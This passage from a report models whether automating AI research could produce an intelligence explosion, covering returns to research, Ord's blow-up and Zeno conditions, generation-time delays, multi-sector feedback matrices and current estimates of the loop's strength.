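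For growth to stay exponential, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as L. Earlier models had in effect set β to 0, which implied that a country with more researchers would grow faster for ever. Jones argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this. In his version, long-run growth depends on population growth, which limits the supply of researchers. According to *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022), American growth has been well above this long-run rate for more than 50 years because people became better educated, less talent was wasted and a rising share of the world's population did research. None of these trends can continue indefinitely.

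The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency, A, doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When effort grows exponentially, yearly effort doubles as often as cumulative effort, so r applies to either. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5, so two doublings of effort bring three doublings of efficiency.

### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now suppose AI does all the research. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute it has, C, and on how little each of them needs. If better algorithms halve what each one needs, the same chips can run twice as many:

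L = C × A

Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed amount of compute, this is the growth law dA/dt = kA^p, and the feedback exponent is

p = 1 + λ − β

Doubling A now affects the growth rate in two opposite ways. It doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it uses up easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ > β, which is equivalent to p > 1 and to r > 1.

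Papers use the letter r for both quantities. Ord's r is the exponent p, while the r in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is λ/β. Both have a threshold of 1, but their values generally differ away from it. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for instance, p is 1.2 and λ/β is 1.5.

Forethought, a research organisation, also explains the threshold without algebra, using the example of an AI researcher that writes one paper a month and needs two papers to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next doubling takes only three papers and the one after that takes 4.5, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and if this pattern continues, efficiency becomes infinite after eight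 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as many papers as the last.

### Two worked cases

Suppose AI does all the research, compute is fixed and the first doubling takes a year. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, that factor is 0.87. The doublings take 1 year, 0.87 years, 0.76 years and so on, and the whole series sums to 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 years. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, the factor is 1.15, so each doubling takes longer than the last and the growth rate falls. The table adds a fixed team of people for comparison.

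| Years | People, β = 0.4 | AI, β = 0.4 | AI, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 12 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 11 | 183 | 16 |
| 7 | 19 | 137,000 | 35 |
| 10 | 36 | infinite from year 7.7 | 95 |

The date depends on the individual values of λ and β, not just on r. If λ were 1 and β were 0.67, r would still be 1.5, but the model would reach infinity after 4.8 years instead of 7.7, because less of the extra effort would be wasted.

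The table may also understate how fast software improves in the fading case, because it assumes that the first doubling takes a year. Automation could shorten that time a lot by suddenly adding an enormous number of AIs that do research. In one of Forethought's examples, r is only 0.7 but the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. Progress that falls short of the threshold could therefore still cause an intelligence explosion, though one that soon slows down.

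Growing compute also speeds up progress. If r is below 1 and compute grows exponentially, efficiency eventually grows exponentially at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of compute. Efficiency then grows three times as fast as compute at r = 0.75 and nine times as fast at r = 0.9. The feedback amplifies the growth in compute, much as a nuclear pile just below criticality amplifies neutrons from an outside source.

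With fixed compute, steady exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence. When people did the research, any positive β was enough, as long as the number of researchers kept growing exponentially. Forethought suggests that exponential growth might survive automation if governments and companies put up barriers when progress felt too fast and removed them when it felt too slow, much as countries tightened and relaxed their Covid restrictions.

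### When AI does only part of the research

Full automation is an extreme assumption. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats research as a set of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. The effect of automating some tasks depends on how well more work on one task can make up for less work on another.

In the most rigid case, every project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and nothing can make up for a missing one. If AI takes over half the tasks and has plenty of computing power, the same staff can concentrate on the other half and finish projects twice as fast. If AI takes over 90%, they can go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. But each gain is a one-off, because once the staff have moved to the remaining tasks, they are the bottleneck again and better AI doesn't speed them up any further. In the equation, L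 is multiplied by 2, 10 or 100 and then stops growing. Aghion and colleagues show that long-run growth is also unaffected in less rigid cases, as long as the tasks are complements (the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1) and ideas get harder to find.

If automation instead never stops, and AI takes over half of the remaining human tasks every year, the staff have half as many tasks to cover each year, so their effective number doubles without any hiring. A then grows exponentially, doubling r times a year. Growth would accelerate only if AI took over a growing share of the remaining tasks each year, or took over all of them.

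The outcome is more explosive if tasks can partly replace each other. Economists' standard middle case is the Cobb–Douglas function, which has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. If AI does a share a of the research and H people do the rest, effective research labour is

L = (CA)^a H^(1−a)

The feedback exponent becomes 1 + aλ − β, so growth accelerates once a is above 1/r. At r = 1.5, AI would need to do more than two-thirds of the research. Aghion and colleagues derive a similar condition for an economy in which machines also produce goods. In their example, machines do half the tasks in both research and production, and the growth rate from a given research effort is inversely proportional to the square root of A. Output then goes to infinity in finite time if doubling the stock of ideas raises output by more than 41%, other things being equal.

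Whether AI must do *all* the research or just most of it depends on the elasticity of substitution. Aghion and colleagues think complements are the natural case, partly because if machines could easily replace researchers, accumulating machines would be enough for explosive growth, without any new automation. Their view seems right for research as a whole, which makes the two-thirds figure look optimistic.

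Automation could also change β. Ideas get harder to find partly because researchers have to learn more before they reach the frontier. An AI that can absorb far more of the literature than a person might not have this problem. Ideas may also get harder to find because the best ones have already been found. AI might be better at finding those that remain, but it wouldn't change what there is to find. Estimates of β from human research combine both effects, so β could be lower for AI, though nobody knows by how much.

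In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues describe how partial automation can backfire. Suppose each innovation has one step that machines can do and another that needs people. If machines get so fast that each innovation is obsolete almost at once, companies can't earn back what they spend on the human step, so they stop paying for it and innovation tapers off. This applies to competing firms that depend on profits from their latest product, and less to a company whose AI improves the tools the company itself uses.

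### Chips and revenue

Besides improving software, AI could speed up its own progress through two hardware loops, by designing better chips and by using robots to make more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds, based on judgement, that each loop could sustain acceleration on its own: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops that seem more likely to accelerate also tend to be slower, since building a chip factory takes much longer than developing an algorithm.

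Feedback loops that are each too weak to produce faster-than-exponential growth can produce it together. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, where progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. They put the strengths of these effects in a matrix, and growth is faster than exponential if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1.

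In an example with two sectors, software and chips, the number of AI researchers a company can run on a fixed budget is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by the computing power a pound buys. A 1% improvement in either therefore adds 1% to the AI research workforce.

AI does all the software research, where r is 0.8. With 1% more AI researchers, software can improve by a further 0.8% before the extra difficulty cancels out the extra effort. AI does only 5% of the chip research, but r is 6 there. (Forethought reports estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for AI chips, which it thinks may be too high.) In the Cobb–Douglas case, the feedback is 5% of 6, or 0.3. That gives the following matrix:

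| A 1% improvement in | Further improvement in software | Further improvement in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Chips | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Neither software nor chip progress would accelerate alone. If chips never improved, a 1% gain in software would lead to a further 0.8%, then 0.64%, then 0.51%. If software never improved, gains in chips would shrink faster, from 1% to 0.3% to 0.09%.

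Together they do accelerate. If software improves by 0.8% and chips by 0.3%, the AI workforce grows by 1.1%, which leads to further gains of 0.88% in software and 0.33% in chips. Both gains are 1.1 times as large as before, and the next round will be 1.1 times as large again. This factor is the dominant eigenvalue. Here it equals 0.8 + 0.3, because a gain in either sector adds equally to the workforce. In a larger network with uneven links, one has to calculate it, but it still measures how much a mix of improvements grows in one round of all the loops.

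Revenue adds an economic loop like Kremer's, with chips in place of people. Better AI earns more money, which buys more compute, which runs more AI researchers. Suppose every 1% rise in A brings in enough money for s% more compute. The workforce then grows by (1 + s)%, and the condition for acceleration becomes r(1 + s) > 1. The fading case in the earlier table has r = 0.75, so it would accelerate if s were above a third.

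Davidson and colleagues include both kinds of loop in a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. Automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. The two-sector example suggests that such a small share can matter this much if software is already close to the threshold, because a weak link to a sector with high returns is then enough to push the total past it. The six-year figure is fragile for the same reason. If software's r had been 0.6 in the example, the eigenvalue would have been 0.9 and growth would have faded. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, which matches what Aghion, Jones and Jones found about complements.

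### What the equations assume

All these models assume power laws, in which λ and β stay the same however large A becomes. Forethought defends this mainly by pointing to other technologies, such as transistors and solar panels, whose costs have fallen by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production over several decades. But that evidence is about production, not research, and Forethought lists the power law among the more likely sources of an error that would overturn its analysis. β must eventually rise as software approaches whatever limits there are. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat the threshold as a test of what is happening now. Progress can pass it for a while, producing a growth spurt, and later drop below it.

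The most doubtful constant is λ. If λ is always 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast, and a year's worth of advances takes just over two hours. Trammell finds this implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to make changes, test them and make further changes in response. There is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools can raise this limit, for example a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to the factory in parallel, or software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

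In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast that limit rises. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual condition still holds. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology itself, a slower explosion still occurs. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 is therefore no longer enough to predict an explosion, although an r below 1 still rules one out when inputs are fixed.

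This is a serious gap in the case for an explosion, because historical estimates of λ come from fields where the number of researchers grew slowly. AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share all their results. But they may also duplicate more of each other's work, because copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed amount of time to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when additional agents stop helping.

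The models also assume that doubling the compute used to run AI doubles the research labour it provides, with λ accounting for any duplicated work. This is reasonable when copies of a model work on separate problems, but less so if the hardest problems need a single, better model instead of more copies.

Finally, the simplest versions use one number, A, for several kinds of progress. Halving the compute needed to train a model doesn't necessarily halve the compute needed to run it, which is the saving that matters in L = C × A. A also has to include gains in ability as well as efficiency. Forethought counts a gain in ability as one doubling if it adds as much to AI's total intellectual output as a doubling of efficiency would. This keeps the equation simple, but no one has a good way to measure how much a gain in ability adds.

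Cunningham and colleagues separate efficiency from capability. In their model, a 1% gain in efficiency affects the speed of further improvement directly, through β, and indirectly, by making AI more capable and so better at research. Efficiency accelerates if the two effects add up to more than 1%. Even then, capability might not accelerate if it were close to a ceiling. They also distinguish the narrow ability to optimise AI from the broader abilities most jobs require. AI could keep getting better at improving its own algorithms while its usefulness elsewhere rose much more slowly.

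## Can growth faster than exponential run to infinity?

In the growth law dA/dt = kA^p, any exponent above 1 makes A infinite at a finite date. The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised by how little is needed to produce this result. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) supposes that computers produce knowledge, and that knowledge makes each computer proportionally faster. Those assumptions give ordinary exponential growth. If the number of computers also grows in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows with the square of knowledge, and knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) adds that lowering the exponent only postpones that date, as long as it stays above 1.

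Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines how far this result depends on the power law. Ord finds that growth can be faster than any exponential and still be finite at every point in time. He argues that this is the normal case once a model accounts for the time it takes to build each new AI.

### The blow-up condition

Suppose A's speed of growth depends on its size in any way at all:

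dA/dt = f(A)

At speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times, from the starting value A₀ upwards, gives the time needed to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

A becomes infinite on that date if this total is finite, and never does if the total is infinite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition, and adds that f(A) must stay above zero as A rises, because otherwise A would stop growing.

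If f(A) = A², A takes 1 − 1/H units of time to climb from 1 to H. This is less than 1 however large H is, so the condition holds. If f(A) = A, growth is exponential and the climb takes ln H units of time, which grows without limit as H increases.

The case f(A) = A ln A lies in between. It grows faster than A, so the growth rate keeps rising and A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the time A takes to grow from e (about 2.7) to H is ln(ln H), which also has no limit as H increases. Reaching a trillion takes 3.3 units of time, and reaching a trillion trillion takes 4.0. Each squaring of the target adds another 0.69, so A can reach any finite target but can't reach infinity in a finite time.

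### Doubly exponential growth

The solution of dA/dt = A ln A is A₀^(e^t). This is doubly exponential growth, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. The next table adds this kind of growth to the report's first example, where A starts at 1 and grows at 70% a year. The doubly exponential column follows dA/dt = 0.7A(1 + ln A), so that all three curves start at the same rate.

| Years | Exponential | Doubly exponential | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
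|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 2.76 | 3.33 |
| 1.4 | 2.66 | 5.28 | 50 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 21 | infinite from year 1.43 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 1,300 | – |
| 4 | 16 | 5 million | – |
| 5 | 33 | 89 trillion | – |

The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred to model progress as double exponential growth. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, gives the equation dW/dt = W + W ln W, where W is knowledge about designing computers. The logarithm represents a network effect. Kurzweil argued that doubling the size of the internet makes it more valuable to each user, but less than twice as valuable. He rejected dW/dt = W² because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. He thought the double exponential fitted the record of computing, with power doubling every three years early in the twentieth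 century and every year by 2005.

Finite resources are no reason to prefer a doubly exponential curve to a hyperbola. Both eventually exceed anything a finite world could hold, the doubly exponential curve only a little later, and a hyperbola can be accurate until shortly before the date when it reaches infinity.

Kurzweil also derived the double exponential by assuming that spending on computers grows exponentially on its own. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, objects that better technology presumably helps to pay for those computers. If spending rises with knowledge at all, the equation becomes a power law with an exponent above 1, and growth again reaches infinity in finite time.

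Ord gives a version for AI research. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose each contributes in proportion to ln A because researchers learn a little from each other. Their combined contribution is then proportional to A ln A. But Ord thinks this result depends on a narrow range of assumptions. Squaring the logarithm makes growth run to infinity again, as Moravec had found, while ideas getting harder to find slows growth.

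In such comparisons, "eventually" can mean only once A is extremely large. If f(A) is A^0.99 × ln A, growth ends up slower than exponential, but A's growth rate keeps rising until A reaches e^100, or about 10⁴³.

### When AI improves in steps

In the differential equations, every gain in A speeds up research at once. But a real improvement speeds up research only after developers have built it into the AI that does the research. The time from one improvement to the next one it helps produce is the generation time, as in a chain reaction.

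Suppose each generation of AI takes a year to produce the next, and ability rises from A to A + A² each time. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3.3 million. Under the continuous law dA/dt = A², it would reach infinity after one year. The stepped version never reaches infinity, because only finitely many generations fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same would be true of a more powerful rule.

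Ord compares this to compound interest. A bank that compounds daily instead of yearly pays somewhat more interest. The frequency of compounding matters much more when growth is faster than exponential. Even then, growth can reach infinity only if it compounds infinitely many times.

A shrinking doubling time isn't enough to identify this difference. In the example, A takes a year to double at first, then an average of 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1 months in successive years. A hyperbola's doubling times shrink in a similar way, but they halve with every doubling of A. Here the doubling time roughly halves with every *generation*, and the later generations contain many doublings. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero therefore shows that growth is faster than exponential, but A can reach infinity only if the generation time also shrinks towards zero.

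### Ord's theorem

Let Tₙ be the time the nth generation takes and ΔAₙ the amount it adds to A. Ord's theorem states that A becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

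If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, A can't rise by more than that total. If the times have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many generations finish within that finite time, and their gains take A beyond every finite level.

Suppose the nth generation takes 1/2ⁿ years. The generations last six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and together they take one year. Even if each adds only 1 to A, A becomes infinite at the end of the year. In Yudkowsky's series of 2 + 1 + ½ + … years, growth reaches infinity after four years for the same reason.

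Now suppose the nth generation takes 1/n years, so the first takes a year, the second six months and the third four months. These times also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their sum, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, grows without limit. A therefore stays finite at every date, even if each generation doubles it.

In practice, A grows far more in the second process. If A doubles in each generation, it passes 1,000 within three years and a billion within four, and reaches about 5 × 10²⁴ by year five. In the first process, A starts at 1 and has reached only 25 with one second of the year left. Almost all of its rise to infinity would have to happen in generations far shorter than any physical process allows.

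Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth generation multiplies A by 2^A but takes 1/n years, so A never becomes infinite. In another, the nth generation adds only 1/n to A and takes 1/n^1.01 years, yet A becomes infinite after about 100.6 years.

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) model separate improvements that arrive at random, and more often as AI gets better. If returns to research (r) are above 1, A still becomes infinite, even though it rises in steps, because the average wait between improvements shrinks quickly enough. In a related model, each improvement helps research only after a fixed delay. A then never becomes infinite, however short the delay. It grows doubly exponentially, and log A eventually multiplies by r over each delay period. With the paper's illustrative r of about 1.39 and a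 three-month delay, the number of digits in A would double roughly every six months. With a one-day delay, it would double every two days, which is an explosion for any practical purpose.

### How short can a generation be?

AI research contains many loops of very different lengths. In Ord's examples, designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography (the technique that prints the most advanced chips) takes decades, while improving pretraining, the main stage of training a model, takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds.

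Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that companies can start using better software almost immediately. But some software improvements require a new model, and training runs can take three months or more.

The fastest loops probably can't keep going by themselves. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold may find some improvements, but the model inside it stays the same, and Ord expects the gains to run out quickly. The short loops in AI research may depend on the long ones, much as a reactor depends on its delayed neutrons.

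Developers could shorten the long loops. Chan and colleagues suggest improving one model repeatedly after its initial training, or making training more efficient, though they say it is unclear how far either can go. If every generation halved the training time, a three-month run would take about two hours after ten halvings and seven seconds after twenty. The Zeno condition would hold as long as this continued. But twenty halvings require a millionfold gain in efficiency, all of it used to train faster rather than to train larger models. Engineers would also have to remove every other delay, such as loading the data and testing the result.

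Ord therefore thinks generation times have a floor. Once they reach it, growth becomes exponential if each generation improves A by the same percentage. With a three-month floor and gains of 50%, for example, A would grow about fivefold a year. If the percentage gain keeps rising with A, growth remains faster than exponential, but A no longer reaches infinity in a finite time.

### Does it matter if growth never reaches infinity?

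Hardly anyone expected growth to reach infinity, so ruling that out changes little by itself. The length of a generation matters more, because it can delay an acceleration by years. The next table uses the earlier case in which AI does all the research on a fixed amount of compute, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4. In the first column, each improvement speeds up research immediately. In the other two, the company updates the AI that does the research only every three months or every year.

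| Years | No delay | Update every three months | Update every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| 5 | 183 | 102 | 39 |
| 7 | 137,000 | 6,200 | 410 |
| 8 | infinite from year 7.7 | 330,000 | 1,900 |
| 10 | – | 3 × 10²⁴ | 166,000 |

A reaches infinity only in the first column. With updates every three months, it still passes a million, but about a year later than it would without delay, so anyone planning for the next decade would need to prepare for much the same thing in both cases. Even with yearly updates, A grows 166,000-fold in ten years, compared with 36-fold when a fixed team of people does the research.

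The delay matters more if software starts out improving faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that full automation could make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if returns to research stay at their estimated level and no other bottleneck appears. Li and colleagues take their parameters from the same work. With efficiency initially doubling about every 4.5 months, their equation reaches the tenfold speed-up after 15 months and infinity after 16.65. If the AIs doing the research improve only through monthly updates, the tenfold speed-up takes about 22 months. With updates every three months, it takes about three years.

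A three-month wait matters so much here because it is nearly as long as the initial doubling time. On a hyperbola, the tenfold speed-up also comes when only a tenth of the time to infinity remains. In this example that is less than two months, too short for a three-month training run. The forecast of a year and a half therefore holds only if companies deploy improvements much more often than they train new models from scratch. They can already do this for some improvements, but nobody has measured what share of progress those account for.

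Ord warns against feeling reassured just because growth would not reach infinity. If AI made research ten times as fast and the curve otherwise kept its shape, society would get a decade of progress every year.

### What rising growth rates can show

Suppose a measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30%, and so on. In the power-law models, a growth rate that keeps rising with A always leads to infinity. But this sequence doesn't. Its growth rate rises by the same amount each month, so after any number of months the rate is finite and so is the total. Ord gives the curve as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. (That formula compounds continuously and gives a 1,340-fold rise in the first year. Compounding once a month gives 310-fold.)

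A true hyperbola can look less alarming than Ord's example for most of its course. With an exponent of 2 and an initial rate of 10% a month, the growth rate is 11% after one month, 12.5% after two and 20% after five. After nine months the quantity has grown tenfold, compared with 34-fold in Ord's example. One month later it is infinite, while the quantity in Ord's example has grown 67-fold.

Early data can't establish which kind of growth is under way, because the blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity. For example, f(A) could equal A² until A reaches a million, then equal a million times A. All data from below a million would fit a hyperbola perfectly, but growth above that would be exponential. If doubling A more than doubles its speed of growth, Ord still counts that as limited evidence for an explosion. He would also look at whether this effect is getting stronger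 or weaker, and at how far generation times could fall. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

Chance makes early detection even harder. Li and colleagues work out how many improvements an observer must see to tell a steady rate of arrival from an accelerating one. With improvements of 10% each and a 5% risk of mistaking either pattern for the other, their approximate formula gives about 29. In their example, those would take about 11 of the 17 months expected before growth runs to infinity. This is a best case, because the observer sees every improvement and already knows the initial rate. With improvements of that size, the typical error in forecasting the date stays at about 14% of the remaining time, whether a year remains or a week.

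Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, are more optimistic about testing. They propose applying the same integral test, known as the Osgood condition, to company records of power use, data traffic and benchmark scores. They also prove that if growth is at least aA^p with p above 1, ability reaches infinity no later than A₀^(1−p)/(a(p − 1)). For a = 0.7, p = 2 and A₀ = 1, that gives the familiar 1.43 years. But the theorem applies only if the inequality holds at every higher level of ability, and company records cover only levels AI has already reached.

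Their results on physical limits also depend on how well AI uses each operation, which might keep improving even when a cap on electricity or data traffic limits how much computing a company can do. If the improvement per operation rises with the square of ability, the equations still allow ability to reach infinity on a fixed power supply. The cap rules this out only if the improvement per operation rises too slowly to pass the blow-up test on its own.

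Sandberg's survey of mostly continuous models found that those with increasing returns generally produce infinities. This finding is a good reason not to assume that growth must be exponential. It doesn't conflict with Ord's result, because these models mostly leave out the time each round of improvement takes.

### When infinity belongs to the measure

Switching to a logarithmic scale can hide faster-than-exponential growth, but it can't hide an infinity. If a quantity grows doubly exponentially, for example, its logarithm grows only exponentially. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. If one of two similar measures reaches infinity, the other does so at the same time, but one can grow faster than exponentially while the other does not.

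Some measures differ because one has a maximum and the other doesn't. Suppose an AI's average error rate starts at one per hour of work and falls in a straight line to zero over two years.

| Years | Errors per hour | Average time between errors | Chance of an error-free hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 hour | 37% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 hours | 61% |
| 1.9 | 0.05 | 20 hours | 95% |
| 2 | 0 | infinite | 100% |

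The time between errors follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite, but this means only that the AI has stopped making errors on this kind of work. Ord describes such cases using a distinction from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at its edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates and not from the black hole. They call this a coordinate singularity, unlike the infinity at the centre, which remains in any coordinates.

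METR's time horizon behaves much like the time between errors. It could in principle become infinite if an AI completed every task of the kinds tested, however long. Forecasts that this will happen are therefore not absurd, but they are less dramatic than they sound, because such an AI might still be poor at learning from few examples, learning on the job or original thinking. Another AI might also solve harder problems with much less compute.

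Algorithmic efficiency has a similar weakness, because even unlimited efficiency might not help with work that has no clear way of scoring the results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency as research output per unit of compute on the tasks AI has taken over. On those definitions, only efficiency could run to infinity, because a share can't exceed 100%. The capability scale that Anbar Jafari and colleagues propose also has a maximum. It measures how close an AI's errors are to the lowest possible level, so it can't become infinite whatever equation they apply to it.

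Growth to infinity in one measure of AI progress contributes to an intelligence explosion only if it makes the next round of research faster or better. An AI that could work forever without a mistake, but no faster than today's AI, would save its developers a lot of checking but would not shorten a three-month training run.

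## How strong is the feedback in AI research today?

Whether AI research can keep accelerating by itself depends on how much progress extra research brings and how much extra research better AI provides. Economists have decades of data on the first question but very little on the second.

### Returns to research in the past

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with results in several industries. Chip makers had long doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over those four decades, the number of transistors doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so returns to research were about 5 doublings in transistors per doubling of effort. For the US economy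 as a whole, the study's figures imply returns of about a third.

Ideas got harder to find in both cases, though in chips each doubling of effort still brought far more than one doubling of results. Cunningham and colleagues note that studies of software and AI, like those of older industries, find that a research team of fixed size makes slower and slower percentage progress.

In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed ways of estimating these returns and tried them on cases that included software, with inconclusive results. Ho and Whitfill (2025) write in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all give a substantial chance that returns are above 1, but the ranges also extend below 1. Forethought's even odds that software progress can sustain its own acceleration reflect the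 same uncertainty. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for returns, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

Better statistical methods can't narrow these ranges much, because the underlying data are poor. Some studies measure research effort by counting papers, which misses ideas that came from other fields or passed from universities to companies. Others count only the staff and computing power of the leading companies, which leaves out everyone else's research. If efficiency triples in a year when recorded effort doubles, the estimated returns are 1.6. But if total effort, including outside research, also tripled, the true returns are 1. For output, Ho and Whitfill point out that researchers often have only an average rate of software progress and have to assume that it was constant.

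### Once round the loop

These figures describe what happens if AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of it. They multiply three quantities:

- **Returns to research:** how much algorithmic efficiency rises for each 1% of extra research effort.
- **Capability gained from efficiency:** how many points more efficient algorithms add to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
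- **Research gained from capability:** how much research effort rises when the models that help with it score one point higher.

If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates even with no additional people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues set returns to research at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. They calculate growth in effort as the average of growth in the number of researchers and growth in compute for experiments, weighted by what companies spend on each. Both inputs have roughly tripled each year, so the weights make little difference.

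To estimate how much capability efficiency gains add, they plot models' ECI scores against the logarithm of their training compute and get a slope of 6.5. If better algorithms help as much as extra compute, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points, and adding one point takes an efficiency gain of 1/6.5, or about 15%.

That also gives the threshold at which each one-point gain in a model's score adds enough research effort to produce the next. With returns of 1, a 15% gain in efficiency takes 15% more research effort, so a model that scores one point higher must raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

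To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not established that AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in spring 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4.

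At 9% per point instead of 15%, the loop has about 0.56 of the strength it needs to sustain itself (using unrounded figures). A 10% gain in efficiency then leads to a further 5.6%, then 3.2%, then 1.8%, with the gains shrinking toward zero. The feedback still matters, because the original gain and those that follow add up to 2.3 times the original.

The choice of scale doesn't affect this result. If Epoch doubled every score on its index, each new point would raise research effort by half as much and a given efficiency gain would bring twice as many points, so the product would still be 0.56.

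The calculation also leaves out the slower loop in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. Including it would raise the total.

### How far to trust 0.56

In a METR (2026) research note, Whitfill and Cunningham called the calibration very loose and "meant to be a first draft". Even the best-documented inputs could move the result across the threshold.

The threefold figure for the growth of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which covers only pretraining. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found slower progress, especially in small models. Whitfill and colleagues put the figure for all of training at 3.5-fold, and Ho put it at tenfold in 2026. The table shows the calculation repeated for each estimate, and for Epoch's sixfold figure from benchmark scores, with everything else unchanged.

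| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Returns to research | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1 | 0.56 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| Epoch AI, benchmark scores | 6-fold | 1.63 | 0.92 |
| Ho, 2026 | 10-fold | 2.10 | 1.18 |

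With the highest estimate, AI progress would already sustain its own acceleration. That row probably overstates the feedback, because research effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If compute for AI researchers grew that fast across the industry and averaged a tenth of research spending, total effort would have grown 2.6-fold in six months instead of 1.7-fold. If efficiency still only tripled each year, returns would then be about 0.6.

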